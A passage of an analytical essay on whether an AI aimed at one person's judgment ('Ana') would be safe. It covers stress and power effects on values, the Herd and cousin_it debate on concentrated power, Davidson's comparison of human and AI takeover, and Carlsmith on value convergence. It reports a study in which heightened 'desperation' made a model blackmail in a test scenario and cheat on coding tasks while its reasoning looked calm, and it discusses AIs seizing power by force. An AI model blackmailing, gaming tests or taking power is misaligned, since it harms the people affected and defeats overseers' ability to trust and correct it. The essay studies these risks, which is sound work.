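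*The irrational hungry judge effect revisited* (Glöckner, 2016) offers another explanation. Favourable rulings take longer, so a judge with a few minutes left before lunch may sensibly avoid starting a case that looks likely to need one. The last cases before the break are then mostly quick refusals. Glöckner's simulations produced a decline in favourable rulings of similar size without any hunger or fatigue. Hunger may still affect real judges, but we can't tell from the 2011 figures how much.

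Ana's twin could go wrong in the same way. If Ana handles simple requests late in the day and refuses most of them, her records will make her look like a director who gets harsher as she tires. The twin may learn that pattern and apply it to a difficult request that arrives at five o'clock, which the real Ana would have put aside until morning.

### Emotional states in language models

According to Peng and colleagues, language models have an advantage because they "do not tire" and can answer each question independently of the previous ones. That helps with surveys, but it also means a twin doesn't share its owner's changes of state. Ana's twin can reproduce the exhaustion in her emails at any hour, but it won't become exhausted when she does.

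A model's answers can change with what it has just read. Ben-Zion and colleagues (2025), in *Assessing and alleviating state anxiety in large language models*, gave GPT-4 a standard questionnaire on which people report their current anxiety, scored from 20 to 80. The model scored about 31 at first, 68 after reading accounts of traumatic events, and 44 when relaxation exercises followed those accounts. These scores are not evidence that the model felt anything or that its decisions changed.

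In *Emotion Concepts and their Function in a Large Language Model* (2026), researchers at Anthropic found patterns of activity inside the model Claude Sonnet 4.5 that correspond to emotions such as desperation and calm. They then artificially strengthened or weakened these patterns. With more "desperation", the model was more likely to blackmail someone in a test scenario and to cheat on programming tasks it couldn't solve. More "calm" made such behaviour less likely. Sometimes the model cheated while its written reasoning remained composed, so someone who read only the text would have missed the change.

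Ana's delegate could therefore decide differently if it reads forty angry messages about the ward before drafting an order than if it reads only the accounts. Nothing ties the size or direction of this change to Ana's own, even though the delegate may look like a faithful copy of her under pressure. Ana drops three points, while the model might drop one or rise two.

Builders could tell the twin which state to imitate, for example by adding "you have slept badly and the board is angry with you" to the prompt. The model would have to predict how Ana in particular reacts. Without examples, it would probably imitate a common idea of how stressed people behave, and research on people gives little support to any single pattern. It might also exaggerate the reaction, as Park and colleagues' twins did in several experiments. A useful test would be to record Ana's answers in both states, hold some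 back, and check whether the twin reproduces her 3-point gap. Ben-Zion's and Anthropic's experiments studied the models themselves and did not compare them with a particular person.

### What a simulation does to the person inside it

Christiano's 2012 scheme puts a copy of Ana somewhere she has never been, so her emails and interviews contain no record of her state of mind there. If she starts alone, isolation could affect her before she has created any companions. Designers may underestimate this effect because they are not isolated themselves. In work by Nordgren and colleagues, being excluded during a short game led people to rate solitary confinement as more painful.

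Adding simulated companions creates other risks. Armstrong worried that social pressures among the simulated people could go badly wrong, or that an ideal environment could twist them in ways nobody can yet predict. A larger and more varied group is more likely to spot a flaw in the scheme, but in his view its social dynamics also have more chances to fail. He thought people today understand their own pressures much better than those their simulated successors would face, so they should work out as much as they can about values beforehand.

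Nobody has ever thought for a thousand years, and a copy could fail long before then. One participant in the debate about Dai's posts noted that a simulated person might remain sane for only an hour of running continuously. Frequent restarts, as in QACI and HCH, avoid this but return her to the same saved state each time. Suppose that state was saved while Ana was under pressure, and in it she rates the closure at 4, with random variation of about 1 point. If 100 copies answer independently, their average will be within about 0.2 points of 4 nearly every time. Averaging cancels the random variation but not the effect of the pressure, so the result looks far more certain than it should.

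The researcher Vladimir Slepnev pointed out that an idealised person might conclude that she is probably in a simulation and behave differently as a result. Ana might stop taking the patients seriously because she doubts that they exist, or she might become more careful than she has ever been because she knows that her answer will govern a powerful AI. In either case, we would learn little about how she normally makes decisions.

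If the simulated Ana's values are partly selfish, she may also start to favour herself over the original Ana. Christiano hoped that learning she was hypothetical would change her views, but that would be another change of values caused by the simulation. If it made her care more about hypothetical people, she might favour the original Ana even less. QACI leaves less time for such changes by giving each copy only a day, but expecting to vanish at the end of it may distress her.

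### A calm copy or the person in the situation

In 2018, the alignment researcher Rohin Shah argued with Dai and Christiano about whether calm conditions are better. Dai had proposed that an AI take its final goal from idealised people who live somewhere familiar and safe. Shah replied that he would often trust the real people in a situation more than idealised people who reasoned about it from a distance. Safe surroundings protect the idealised people from manipulation, but also make everyone else's circumstances unfamiliar to them, which is a distribution shift in the opposite direction from the one Dai feared.

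His example was the journalist Christopher Hitchens, who is said to have thought waterboarding acceptable until he volunteered to undergo it in 2008. Hitchens must already have known that it was very unpleasant, yet the experience seems to have taught him something that descriptions hadn't. An idealised Hitchens in a comfortable room might have continued to approve of waterboarding.

The story may not be accurate. Hitchens certainly underwent waterboarding and wrote afterwards that it was torture. *Did Christopher Hitchens change his mind about waterboarding* looked for earlier statements that it wasn't, and found only hints, such as an article that called an interrogation that included waterboarding "rough". Malcolm Nance, a military officer who had discussed the subject with him, said that Hitchens did change his mind. But Nance also called him a proponent of torture, which Hitchens's published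 articles contradict. The investigation concluded that the story is "probably true". One reader thought the evidence was too weak to support even that conclusion, and another suspected that Hitchens had already changed his mind and underwent waterboarding to give his position more weight.

Christiano answered that an idealised person can choose any experience she thinks would improve her views. She could undergo waterboarding, or live for a month as a patient an hour from the nearest hospital. Dai added that she could wait until she had found a safe way to do so, whereas real people have to face strange situations before they are ready. Shah accepted this and withdrew his claim that real people deserve more trust. He had thought idealisation was meant to avoid dangerous experiences rather than to control when they happen.

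He still had a narrower objection, that an idealised person might refuse an experience because it would hurt, even if the experience mattered for a decision about someone else. The simulated Ana has little to gain from a month of illness, and the patients have no way to make her go through it.

Christiano's answer also assumes that the lesson will still affect the simulated Ana's judgment after the experience ends, and the experiments give some reason to doubt this. Pain that had ended minutes earlier made no difference to judgments about torture, and earlier arousal had no detectable effect on the answers that Ariely and Loewenstein's 12 participants gave when calm. If Hitchens did change his mind for good, he is a counterexample, perhaps because he wrote down his conclusion and defended it in public. If the lesson does not last, Ana might have to decide while she is still in pain, without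 the calm that idealisation was supposed to provide. She should at least record her judgment during the experience and have to explain any later change.

### Deciding which state should count

One remedy is to send Ana a few questions on her phone at random moments for several weeks, so that the records reflect how often she is under pressure rather than when she writes the most emails. If she is under pressure half the time, the average rises from 4.9 to 5.5 and the board closes the ward. But the twin's output is still an average, which doesn't match the number she would give either under pressure or when calm.

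Keeping the states apart would be more useful. The twin could report "7 when calm, 4 under pressure", and a delegate could act only when both ratings reach 5. A plan with ratings of 8 and 6 would go ahead, while the closure would go back to Ana. A low rating in either state blocks action, so this rule suits decisions where waiting does little harm. It also covers only the states in the sample. Nobody can ethically record Ana in severe pain or panic, and no record exists of her in the situations that a very powerful AI might create.

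Ana could instead choose which state has authority, as people do when they hand a friend their car keys before they start drinking. But she has to make this choice in some state. When calm, she would probably favour her calm judgment, and calm judgment was worse in the torture experiments. Dai suggested that idealised people should deliberate about whether to learn from experience or from reflection, then do whatever they decide is best, but this already relies on deliberation to make the choice. A rule that depends on the subject might work better. Ana could trust her rested judgment about the budget, and give more weight to what she thought as a patient when judging how much pain matters.

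People may also be worse at binding themselves than the car keys example suggests. An influential study by Ariely and Wertenbroch supported using deadlines to commit one's later self to a task. *Replication of "Procrastination, Deadlines, and Performance"* (2026) repeated one of its experiments with adult participants and did not get the original results. Deadlines for schoolwork or proofreading are very different from moral authority over an AI, but the finding weakens the support for assuming that such commitments help.

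Delay is the simplest remedy. If Ana has to approve a closure on two days a week apart, one bad night or one careless click isn't enough to approve it. The delay has to include whatever she needs for her stress or fatigue to pass. An extra simulated week does no good if she spends it awake at a terminal, or if the program restores her brain to the same tired state every morning.

Waiting also doesn't help when the state lasts. A hospital can be short of money for years, and a patient's pain may never stop. If Ana's job always puts her under pressure, she will give the same 4 a week later, and the board may take the repetition as proof that it is her settled view.

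## What power does to a person's values

Power can also last a long time. If an AI carries out Ana's wishes, she can affect more people in more ways than a hospital director normally can, and she may keep that power for the rest of her life. Lord Acton, a nineteenth-century historian, wrote that power tends to corrupt and absolute power corrupts absolutely. If he was right, an AI could damage Ana's judgment just by obeying her.

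### Three meanings of "power corrupts"

The saying that power corrupts combines three claims. Worse people may be more likely to seek power and win it. Power may change people who were decent when they got it. Or it may reveal traits they already had, because they no longer have to behave well to get what they want. We can rarely separate these using historical evidence. If a director becomes cruel after a promotion, she may have wanted the job because it would let her be cruel, become cruel while doing it, or always been cruel but hidden it until then.

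The first claim matters even if power never changes anyone. Suppose that 5% of candidates have terrible values, as in the example of the five directors, and that they are four times as likely as others to seek and win power. They would then make up (0.05 × 4) ÷ (0.05 × 4 + 0.95), or about 17%, of those who hold power.

Each claim has different implications for when to copy someone.

| If this is true | A copy made before Ana gains power | A copy made afterwards |
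|---|---|---|
| Worse people seek power | Is only as good as the person chosen, so it helps to choose someone who didn't seek the role | Has the same values as the earlier copy |
| Power changes people | Keeps her earlier values, unless the copy gains power too | Includes the changes |
| Power reveals hidden traits | Has the traits if it reproduces her brain, but may lack them if its builders used her emails and interviews | Is more likely to show them, because her records now do |

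If power makes people worse, a copy made before a person gains power looks safer. But the simulated Ana in Christiano's 2012 scheme knows that her answer will govern a very powerful AI, so she has far more power than the Ana who was scanned, and that power could change her during the simulation. If power makes people better, an early copy would preserve her values from before they improved.

### Herd's case for secure power

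In 2026, Seth Herd, who writes about AI alignment, and a LessWrong user called cousin_it debated how risky it would be for a superintelligent AI to follow the instructions of one person or a few people. They exchanged private drafts for about a month, revising them in response to each other over about ten rounds, and still disagreed when they published the final versions. Herd expects the first very powerful AIs to follow instructions and thinks a small number of people will probably control them.

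Herd argues that "secure power probably purifies," and blames competition for most of the harm that people attribute to power. If past rulers lost their position, they and their families risked death or torture, so they had strong reasons to be ruthless. A ruler with a loyal superintelligent AI and no rivals would be safer than anyone in history has been. Herd expects such a person's defensive instincts to fade and their character to improve over decades or centuries.

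Herd also thinks that ignorance and incompetence caused many of the deaths under dictatorships. In the Soviet Union, a regional party chief promised Khrushchev that he would triple meat production, then slaughtered so many animals to meet the target that production fell badly in later years. An honest and extremely capable adviser could have warned Khrushchev of this. Herd doubts that an AI this capable would flatter its ruler by accident. The ruler would have to order it to, and would remember doing so.

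Finally, such a ruler could be generous while giving up almost nothing. Herd uses the example of Russian nobles, who seem to have exploited their serfs mainly for money and to have treated them worst when facing financial ruin. He admits that everything he knows about this period comes from asking two AI models, so the example illustrates his argument more than it supports it. A ruler whose AI could make everyone rich would only have to tell it to, which would take just slightly more goodwill than ill will towards other people. Herd thinks the great majority of people have that.

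Herd puts the chance of a good or very good outcome at 90% to 99%. For the people most likely to gain control of such an AI, he puts the chance of a truly horrible outcome at 1% to 10%. In that outcome, someone extremely sadistic or lacking in empathy takes charge, and the results could be worse than extinction. These numbers are his own judgment, and he says they are very uncertain. He also worries that a decent ruler might make a serious moral mistake and never correct it, such as failing to recognise that some AIs can suffer. He thinks a small cooperative group would be safer than one person because an exceptionally bad individual would be less likely to gain full control.

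### cousin_it's reply

cousin_it thinks history shows the opposite pattern, in which rulers treat people worse when their power over them is more absolute and less accountable. His main example is Leopold II, who was good to the Belgians and horrible to the Congolese at the same time. The same man ruled both peoples, so cousin_it attributes the difference to how much power he had over each.

This comparison is stronger than one between a kind king and a cruel one, but power was not the only difference. Rubber made forced labour in the Congo profitable, and Herd blames greed for what happened there. cousin_it anticipates this reply and accepts that a ruler with a superintelligent AI wouldn't need anyone's labour, but notes that the early United States didn't need Native Americans' labour either, and that this didn't protect them. Herd answers that settlers wanted their land, which was another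 competition for resources.

Neither case shows how a ruler would treat people who have nothing he wants. cousin_it suggests such a ruler might still prefer to replace them. Even if he had resources to spare for his favourite creatures, he could design new ones he liked better, or keep a few people and discard the rest. He might also sincerely want to improve everyone according to his ideology, for instance by forcing gay people into conversion therapy.

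cousin_it also doubts that the honest adviser would keep its job, because rulers have always liked advisers who agree with them. He cites the US government's demand that Anthropic's AI not restrict it. A ruler whose AI always agreed with him could drift into a world of his own, and other people might come to seem less important or less real to him.

Herd concedes that leaders attract flatterers and avoid people who raise painful questions, and that they may tell an AI to flatter them as a result. His argument therefore depends on a ruler who can silence criticism at any moment but chooses not to, perhaps for centuries. If an assistant told Ana every morning that closing the ward had been a mistake, she might change the setting within a week.

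Herd and cousin_it also disagree about whether giving powerful AI to many people would be safer. Herd fears that someone would use it to invent a weapon nobody could stop, and that preventing this would require surveillance that concentrates power again. cousin_it expects defences to improve along with weapons, and says that famines killed millions in India under British rule but stopped with independence. He expects that if several rulers competed, those who spent least on ordinary people would win. Herd shares this worry but treats it as a reason to prefer a single ruler.

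In the comments, cousin_it argued that if people were naturally good enough, rich countries wouldn't have so much easily preventable homelessness. Herd replied that resources would be so vast that even 1% would make everyone better off than anyone has ever been. This answers the worry that a ruler would keep most of the wealth, but nobody could force a ruler who refused to share even that 1%.

### Comfort and moral growth

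One commenter thought that a perfectly comfortable ruler might stop developing morally. People often improve because necessity or a painful event forces them to, and this ruler would face neither unless he asked to. The commenter imagined a three-year-old whose AI gives her whatever she asks for, and whose mind matures only if she asks for that too. It is hard to predict what she would become, and an adult with unlimited power might be no more predictable.

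The commenter read Herd as assuming a small chance each day that the ruler would ask for help in becoming wiser, so that given enough time he almost certainly would. But he might first ask for something that ends his interest in becoming wiser, such as permanent contentment. If the daily chance is 1 in 10,000 for the wise request and 1 in 1,000 for the other, the chance that the wise request comes first is 0.0001 ÷ (0.0001 + 0.001), or about 9%, however long he has.

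Herd replied that the average person's existing values, combined with great power and intelligence, would already produce good results, so he didn't need the ruler's values to change. This is easier to defend than the claim that power improves a person's values. But if the outcome depends on values the ruler already has, it matters much more who becomes the ruler. That would do little to reassure one critic of Leake's QACI scheme, who distrusted even their own extrapolated values.

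Another commenter noted that people who are physically safe still worry about what others think of them, so a ruler might try to control culture to protect his reputation. Herd agreed this was a concern. He thought the easiest way to earn approval would be to make people's lives better, but acknowledged that a ruler could instead have the AI make everyone admire him.

Both debaters would rather avoid the choice between one ruler and many. cousin_it would prefer that nobody build powerful AI, or that any such AI follow human morality instead of obeying a particular person. Herd would prefer a slowdown or a pause, and agrees that an AI with good values of its own would be better than one that obeys a ruler. He compares one ruler with many because he fears these may be the only options left.

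### Takeover by a human or by an AI

In January 2025, Tom Davidson asked in Forethought's *Human Takeover Might be Worse than AI Takeover* whether it would be worse for a person to take over the world with the help of AI or for an AI to take over by itself.

Davidson thinks that AI systems will probably live up to human moral standards better than a randomly chosen person. Evolution often rewarded people for selfishness, and ordinary life still does, whereas developers can monitor an AI closely in training and reward it for being kind and honest. He adds that this may be too optimistic about future systems, because they will get more of their training from automated tasks that reward only success.

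An average person or AI doesn't seize the world, so a takeover is evidence about whoever did it. A takeover by an AI suggests that its developers' alignment methods failed, while one by a person suggests "dark triad" traits: narcissism, a readiness to manipulate others, and psychopathy.

An invented example shows how this can reverse the answer. Suppose we score values on a scale where higher is better, and human values average 0 with a standard deviation of 1. AI values average 1, but their standard deviation is 3 because we know much less about them. If only humans and AIs with values below −2 would take over, the humans who did so would average −2.4 and the AIs −3.6.

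| | Humans | AIs |
|---|---|---|
| Average values overall | 0 | 1 |
| Average after a takeover, if bad values cause it | −2.4 | −3.6 |
| Average after a takeover, if lack of restraint causes it | −1.9 | −0.4 |

Davidson then argues that whether someone seizes power depends more on their restraint, meaning their respect for law, property and other people's freedom, than on what they want in the long run. Developers might give an AI good goals but fail to stop it from pursuing them by force. The last row of the table assumes that the same proportions of humans and AIs take over as before, but that they are now the ones with the least restraint. With a correlation between restraint and good values of 0.8 in humans and 0.3 in AIs, the AIs that take over again have better values than the humans who do. Nobody knows the real correlations, so a takeover could be stronger evidence of bad values in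 a human than in an AI, or the reverse.

Davidson also thinks people are more likely than AIs to want revenge or enjoy cruelty, and to make disastrous errors when handling threats, though a person who took an AI's advice could avoid those errors. But he anticipates part of Herd's case, arguing that people with dark-triad traits often harm others to get something, and that a ruler who already has everything would have less reason to do so. Overall, he leans towards thinking that takeover by an AI would be less bad than takeover by a person.

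Readers of the LessWrong version, *Human Takeover Might Be Worse than AI Takeover*, disagreed about what its arguments showed. One came away thinking a human takeover would be better on average. Another argued that an AI would be much more likely to cause human extinction, because almost no competent person wants that. A third replied that no human has ever had enough power to test this. Even Hitler needed other people's cooperation, this reader argued, and we can't assume he would have kept them alive if machines could have replaced them.

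Conditioning on how a person gained power also matters, though less, for an AI aimed at Ana's judgment. If a hospital board appointed her, we learn little about her restraint. If she gained control by excluding everyone who could have stopped her, we should give less weight to her earlier reputation for kindness.

### Supervisors, emotions and moral identity

Psychologists can randomly assign power in an experiment, so the participants who receive it haven't sought it out. In 1972, David Kipnis had 28 business students supervise workers in a simulated task. Half had formal powers, such as raising or cutting pay and transferring workers, while the rest had to rely on persuasion.

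*Replication of Kipnis' "Does Power Corrupt?"* (MacLellan, 2013) reports that students with formal powers made 198 attempts to influence their workers and used persuasion in only 16% of them. Students without these powers used persuasion every time, but they had no alternative, so this mainly shows that people use the tools they have. More interestingly, students with power rated their workers' performance lower and were less likely to credit the workers' own motivation. Only 35% of them wanted to meet a worker for coffee, compared with 79% of students without power.

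These figures are uncertain because each group had only about 14 students. MacLellan searched for a direct replication and asked several leading researchers, but found none. In MacLellan's own pilot, supervisors who had formal power used it in only one of 16 attempts, and having it made no obvious difference to how they rated their workers. The pilot was also too small to settle the matter.

In 2003, Keltner, Gruenfeld and Anderson proposed the theory that has guided most later research. They argued that people with power pay more attention to rewards, feel more positive emotion, think more automatically and act with less inhibition. They expected people without power to notice threats and hold back. A meta-analysis, *The approach-inhibition theory of power* (2025), tested these predictions with 1,712 results from 269,534 participants and found good support for the theory. Emotion explained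 more of power's effect on behaviour than thinking did.

Tyler Sabey, who led the meta-analysis, explains in W. P. Carey School's *Why power makes people bolder* (2026) that people with power are more likely to help others and also to be aggressive or take risks, so the theory doesn't predict that power makes people worse. He compares power to caffeine because it strengthens what is already there. His view is close to the claim that power reveals what people are already like, although a trait that mattered little before may do serious damage once power strengthens it.

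*Does power corrupt or enable?* (DeCelles, DeRue and colleagues, 2012) found a similar split in a survey of working adults and a laboratory experiment. Both measured moral identity, which is how important being moral is to a person's sense of self. People with a weak moral identity acted more selfishly when they felt powerful, while those with a strong one acted less selfishly, apparently because power made them more aware of the moral side of a decision.

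Other work supports the idea that power's effects depend on the person. *Being the boss is not always good* (Foulk, 2018) reports that agreeable employees were less likely than others to become abusive when they felt powerful. In two further experiments, power increased or decreased cheating depending on whether people had just been thinking of reasons for or against it. If power makes people more confident in whatever they are already thinking, an AI that chooses what Ana reads before a decision has considerable influence over how she uses her power.

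Selection and change can also reinforce each other. The University of Melbourne's *Power corrupts because it inflates narcissism* describes research by Nicole Mead and others in which giving people power increased their sense of entitlement and willingness to exploit others, particularly among those who wanted power most. If so, giving control to whoever fights hardest for it would put it in the hands of the people power corrupts most.

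### Leaders who broke their own rules

*Leader corruption depends on power and testosterone* (Bendahan, Zehnder and colleagues, 2015) reports experiments that used real money and gave some people control over others' pay. In the first, the researchers randomly appointed 162 students as leaders, each with one or three followers. Every leader could leave the payments as they were, take slightly less so that the followers gained more, or take 50 extra points, which cost the followers 60 in total. Some leaders could also take 150 extra points, which cost their followers 180.

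| | Three options | Four options |
|---|---|---|
| One follower | 39% | 59% |
| Three followers | 61% | 78% |

The table shows that the estimated share of leaders who chose a selfish option doubled from the least powerful group to the most powerful. But leaders with a fourth option also had a larger prize available. When the same total loss was split among three followers, each person lost 20 points instead of 60, which may have felt less cruel. The researchers define power partly as having more options and more people to use them on, so we can't tell from their results whether power changed leaders' values or gave them a better opportunity to act on the values they already had.

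In the second experiment, the researchers first asked participants what a responsible leader should do, and told everyone the results. Only about 3% chose the selfish option. The researchers then appointed 168 leaders, who made five decisions in each of three stages. All began with one follower. Some received two more followers in the second stage and the very selfish option in the third.

Among leaders who had rejected the selfish option beforehand, 47% of those with low power never chose it in the last two stages, compared with 19% of those with high power. Leaders who chose it at least half the time made up 20% of the low-power group and 52% of the high-power group. Leaders whose power stayed the same were about as selfish at the end as at the start, so time alone didn't corrupt them. Most of the increase among the others came in the third stage, when the most profitable option appeared.

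Students who scored higher on a personality measure of honesty behaved less selfishly at first, but honesty didn't protect them from the effect of power as they gained more of it. This conflicts with DeCelles and colleagues' more hopeful finding about people with a strong moral identity. The results could differ because honesty and moral identity are different measures, or because the later experiment offered larger rewards. Power also had a stronger effect on leaders with high testosterone, but this finding needs to be replicated before anyone uses it to choose leaders.

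Giurge, van Dijke and colleagues (2019), in *Does power corrupt the mind?*, varied the same two elements of power and found that leaders with more followers relied less on moral principles in their reasoning. This is some evidence that power changes the person as well as what they have the opportunity to do, at least during an experiment.

### How well the findings hold up

Many studies created a feeling of power by asking people to remember a time when they had it, and some of the best-known results from this method have failed to replicate. In a famous experiment by Galinsky and colleagues, people who felt powerful were more likely to draw a letter E on their own forehead so that it read correctly to themselves and backwards to anyone facing them. The researchers took this as a sign that power makes people worse at seeing another person's point of view. FORRT's *Power and Perspectives Not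 Taken* lists one replication attempt, from a large project called Many Labs 3, and records it as a failure.

Calin-Jageman and Kasprzyk (2017), in *Direct and Conceptual Replications of Galinsky Et Al. (2006) Experiment 1*, tried to replicate the effect with three samples, only one of which leaned in the expected direction. Their combined estimate was too imprecise to exclude a modest effect in either direction. Lammers, Dubois and colleagues (2017), in *Ease of Retrieval Moderates the Effects of Power*, responded to such doubts by arguing that the method's effects depend on how easily people can recall a time when they had power. They may be right, but an effect that depends on ease of recall is a weak basis for predicting what a ruler would do.

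Fraud is another reason to treat this research with care. A 2009 paper by Lammers, Stoker and Stapel reported that power over others and freedom from others' influence had opposite effects on stereotyping. Diederik Stapel later admitted to fabricating data in other research, and journals retracted dozens of his papers. The independent *Replication of Study 1 in “Differentiating Social and Personal Power”* is therefore better evidence than the original, whether or not the original data were sound. It had 295 participants instead of 113 and reproduced only part of the stereotyping result, with a much smaller effect. It did not reproduce the effect on people's readiness to act.

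Meta-analyses are mixed on whether power harms other people. Zhang and Wei (2023) combined 132 samples and found that power was associated with more unethical behaviour, while status, meaning other people's respect, was associated with less. Zhu, He and Sun (2024), in *The effects of state power on prosocial behavior*, pooled 106 results from 14,871 people whom researchers had temporarily made to feel powerful. On average, power had no significant effect on how much they helped, gave or cooperated.

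Zhu and colleagues found that power affected public and private behaviour very differently. It made people more helpful by 0.75 standard deviations when others could see what they did, and less helpful by 0.37 when nobody could, although the second estimate just missed statistical significance. Only 23 of the 106 results specified whether others could see the behaviour. The paper's data table also has errors, such as an effect of −0.88 with a confidence interval from 0.62 to 1.14, so the exact figures may be unreliable.

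If the difference is real, it is relevant to Herd's ruler. Powerful people may behave well in public because they want respect, which they usually have to earn. A ruler who could have an AI produce admiration on demand would lose that reason to behave well.

### From a laboratory to a secure ruler

Herd could object that none of these experiments resembles the situation he describes. Participants hold power for about an hour, over a few strangers and small sums of money, and have no chance to grow wiser over a century. The results can't show how a secure ruler would develop, and they don't support a figure such as 1% or 10%.

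Bendahan and colleagues' experiment tests one part of Herd's argument, his claim that abuse of power comes from insecurity and ignorance. The leaders in the experiment were secure in a limited sense, because they hadn't competed for their positions, they acted anonymously, and no follower could punish or replace them. They also had full information about what each choice would cost. Yet most of the high-power leaders broke a rule they had endorsed earlier the same day.

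Those leaders did not have abundance. Each extra point was worth money to them, whereas Herd's ruler would gain nothing by taking from anyone. The experiments therefore weaken the claim that security is enough, but great wealth might still make people generous. *Wealthier people are slightly more prosocial according to large meta analysis* (Kara-Yakoubian, 2025) modestly supports this, reporting that people of higher social class were slightly more likely to be generous or cooperative across more than 1,100 results. But being well off in a society with laws and neighbours is very different from owning everything in it.

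Cislak, Cichocka and colleagues (2018), in *Power corrupts, but control doesn’t*, distinguish power over other people from control over one's own life, though a high position usually brings both. They link antisocial tendencies to power over others but not to control over one's own life. Much of what Herd finds reassuring about secure power, namely safety, health and freedom from threats, is control of this second kind. An AI could give Ana all of that without giving her authority over anyone else. The ruler Herd describes would have both power and control, and no experiment shows which would matter more at that scale.

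### What Ana's twin can tell us about a powerful Ana

A twin built from Ana's ordinary life is based on records of her handling budgets, colleagues and one hospital. None of those records show her making a decision that nobody could question. Using the twin to predict such decisions is a distribution shift, and more data of the same kind won't fix it. Suppose one director would stay kind with unlimited power and another wouldn't. If the risk of dismissal makes both behave well now, both will write the same emails, and we could no more tell them apart from 10,000 of those emails than from 10.

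Asking her directly wouldn't help much. If a twin's builders had interviewed the leaders in Bendahan and colleagues' study before the game, about 96% would have said that a responsible leader doesn't take the selfish option. A twin that treated those answers as forecasts would have predicted almost no selfish choices from the high-power leaders who gave them, yet 81% of those leaders made at least one. The leaders may have been sincere, since they were describing how a leader should behave, and some may also have misjudged how they would act once the money was available.

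Emails and interviews also mostly record what Ana does when other people can see it. If power makes people kinder in public and less kind in private, these sources will make her look kinder than she is. The most useful evidence would come from times when she could have taken advantage of someone without being caught, but few people keep records of those.

The builders could tell the twin that Ana now controls a superintelligent AI and ask what she would do. Its answer would probably reflect what the language model has learned about rulers from history and fiction, along with its training to give considerate answers. The twin can also choose the generous option without giving up money, comfort or admiration, so its choice is weak evidence that Ana would be generous.

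A better test would build twins of people before an experiment like Bendahan's, give the people real power over others' pay, and check whether each twin predicted how much its person changed. None of the twin tests described earlier did this, including those from 2025 and 2026. The economic games in the Stanford study came closest.

Even if the twin passed, that would only show that it could predict how Ana behaves when she has a little power. The hospital could learn more by extending her authority in small steps, recording how she uses it, and letting the board take it back. But she would know throughout that the board could do so, so her conduct can't show how she would behave if nobody could remove her.

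## Whether different people would reach the same values after long reflection

The choice of Ana as the person to simulate would matter much less if long reflection led nearly everyone to the same values. Her faults, including any that power gave her, would disappear as she reflected, and an AI's builders could simulate almost anyone. If people's values still differ after long reflection, the builders' choice of person determines the outcome for everyone else.

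Suppose again that 5% of candidates have terrible values. QACI's defender, discussing Bankman-Fried and Mao, estimated a 60% chance that nearly everyone would converge on the same values. If that is right and the shared values would be good, the risk from choosing one person at random falls from 5% to 2%. But the shared values might instead be ones that would horrify us now.

### Reasons to expect agreement

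Humans have similar bodies and brains, and nearly all want food, safety and company. Many moral disagreements also come from disagreements about facts. Forethought's *Convergence and Compromise* (2025) gives the example of two people who disagree about legalising euthanasia only because they expect it to have different effects. Ana and a nurse might disagree about the ward because Ana thinks an ambulance takes 40 minutes to reach the next hospital and the nurse thinks it takes 80. More information would settle that, and an advanced AI could also point out mistakes in their reasoning.

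Herd predicts that most people would end up with "roughly libertarian utilitarianism", by which he means they would want others to be happy and free while keeping a lot of resources for their own projects. He bases this on human drives and logic, not on a belief in objective moral truth. He counts on most people's goodwill and doubts that many could hold a grudge for centuries. He accepts that some people want others to suffer and might never stop, but he finds it hard to imagine a ruler who fills the universe with suburbs or corporate boardrooms and never thinks of anything better.

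One commenter compared this to a Christian who can't imagine that anyone would live forever without trying to worship God. People who hold a view often expect careful thought to lead to it. The commenter added that the ruler's AI would influence which values he reached. An AI that kept pointing out contradictions might lead him towards Herd's view, but another could tell him, perhaps correctly, that he would be happier as a Confucian or a Scientologist.

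This shows that Herd's failure to imagine other endings is weak evidence for his prediction, though he may still be right. His prediction is also broad enough to fit both a ruler who keeps a tenth of all resources for his own projects and one who keeps nine-tenths.

### Carlsmith's argument from extreme cases

The philosopher Joe Carlsmith makes the case against convergence in *An even deeper atheism*, using an argument that people usually apply to AI. Yudkowsky has argued that human value is fragile. An AI with almost all our values, but no dislike of boredom, might fill the future with one excellent experience repeated endlessly, a future he thinks would be worth almost nothing. This is extremal Goodhart again, because the two sets of values agree about ordinary options but not about extreme ones.

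Carlsmith points out that this reasoning also applies to people. Some of his friends would be content with endlessly repeated bliss, or with life inside a machine that provides perfect but unreal experiences. If reflection didn't change their minds, Yudkowsky would have to see them as he sees an AI that turns the universe into paperclips, the standard example of an AI with a worthless goal.

People seem to agree more than this suggests because they mostly discuss familiar cases. Carlsmith quotes the blogger Scott Alexander, who compares moral theories to train lines in the San Francisco Bay Area that share a route at first and then split toward opposite sides of the map. A utilitarian and a religious believer both oppose stealing from the poor. But with unlimited power, Alexander suggests, the utilitarian might fill the universe with rats on heroin, and the believer might have everyone sing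 praises in giant cubes of semiprecious stone.

Different people might not reach the same values even after long reflection. Yudkowsky argues that failed predictions correct an AI's false beliefs but don't correct its goals in the same way. Many different goals are internally consistent, so an AI reflecting on its values could settle on any of them. Carlsmith replies that people also start with conflicting motives, and that small details may affect how they resolve the conflicts. Even people who all want to maximise pleasure might settle on slightly different definitions of it, and then regard one another's ideal universes as nearly worthless. Selfishness divides people further, since each person wants good things for themselves.

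Someone who accepted every step of the argument would trust nobody else with unlimited power. She couldn't even trust her future self, whose values might change after she read a book or fell in love.

Carlsmith presents this view as where certain assumptions lead, not as his own, and thinks many of those assumptions are open to question. He expects that "tons of humans" would do far better than a paperclip-maximising AI, both in leaving people alive and in making the future good to live in. He also cites the researcher Katja Grace, who notes that Yudkowsky's examples remove a whole component of value. She compares this to a face without a nose, which also looks wrong, but which programs that learn to draw faces hardly ever produce.

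His own conclusion is mainly about power. People can live together without identical values because laws, rivals and many other limits stop any one of them from reshaping everything. Convergence would make an AI that serves one person less dangerous, but at present these limits mean we don't have to rely on convergence.

### Objections to the argument

Several readers thought the argument exaggerated how far people's values would diverge. One pointed out that a person can want other people to get what they want. If Ana wants this for her patients, her values can't diverge completely from theirs, because hers refer to theirs. The reader thought reflection might preserve this concern "if you pick the right human", so the choice of person still matters.

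Another reader imagined a world where everyone wants tasty food for themselves and nobody minds if others starve. Each person would be a terrible ruler by the others' standards, yet they could all support an AI that feeds everybody. People may only need an AI to include their values, not to be controlled by them. This works well when they design the AI together, but if it serves just one of them, that person has no reason to include the others' values.

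A third doubted that people's moral theories guide them much. On this view, Ana acts on instincts she shares with other people and uses a theory to justify her actions. If her theory recommended rats on heroin, she would change the theory. That seems right for many people, but it doesn't answer Dai's worry that instincts fail in unfamiliar situations.

Another objection was that Carlsmith's reasoning implies that ordinary population growth is bad for each of us, since it adds people whose values differ from ours. Someone replied that the argument is about extreme power, and that people's concerns overlap in everyday life. For example, almost nobody wants to remove the oxygen from the atmosphere.

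### Why more time may not help

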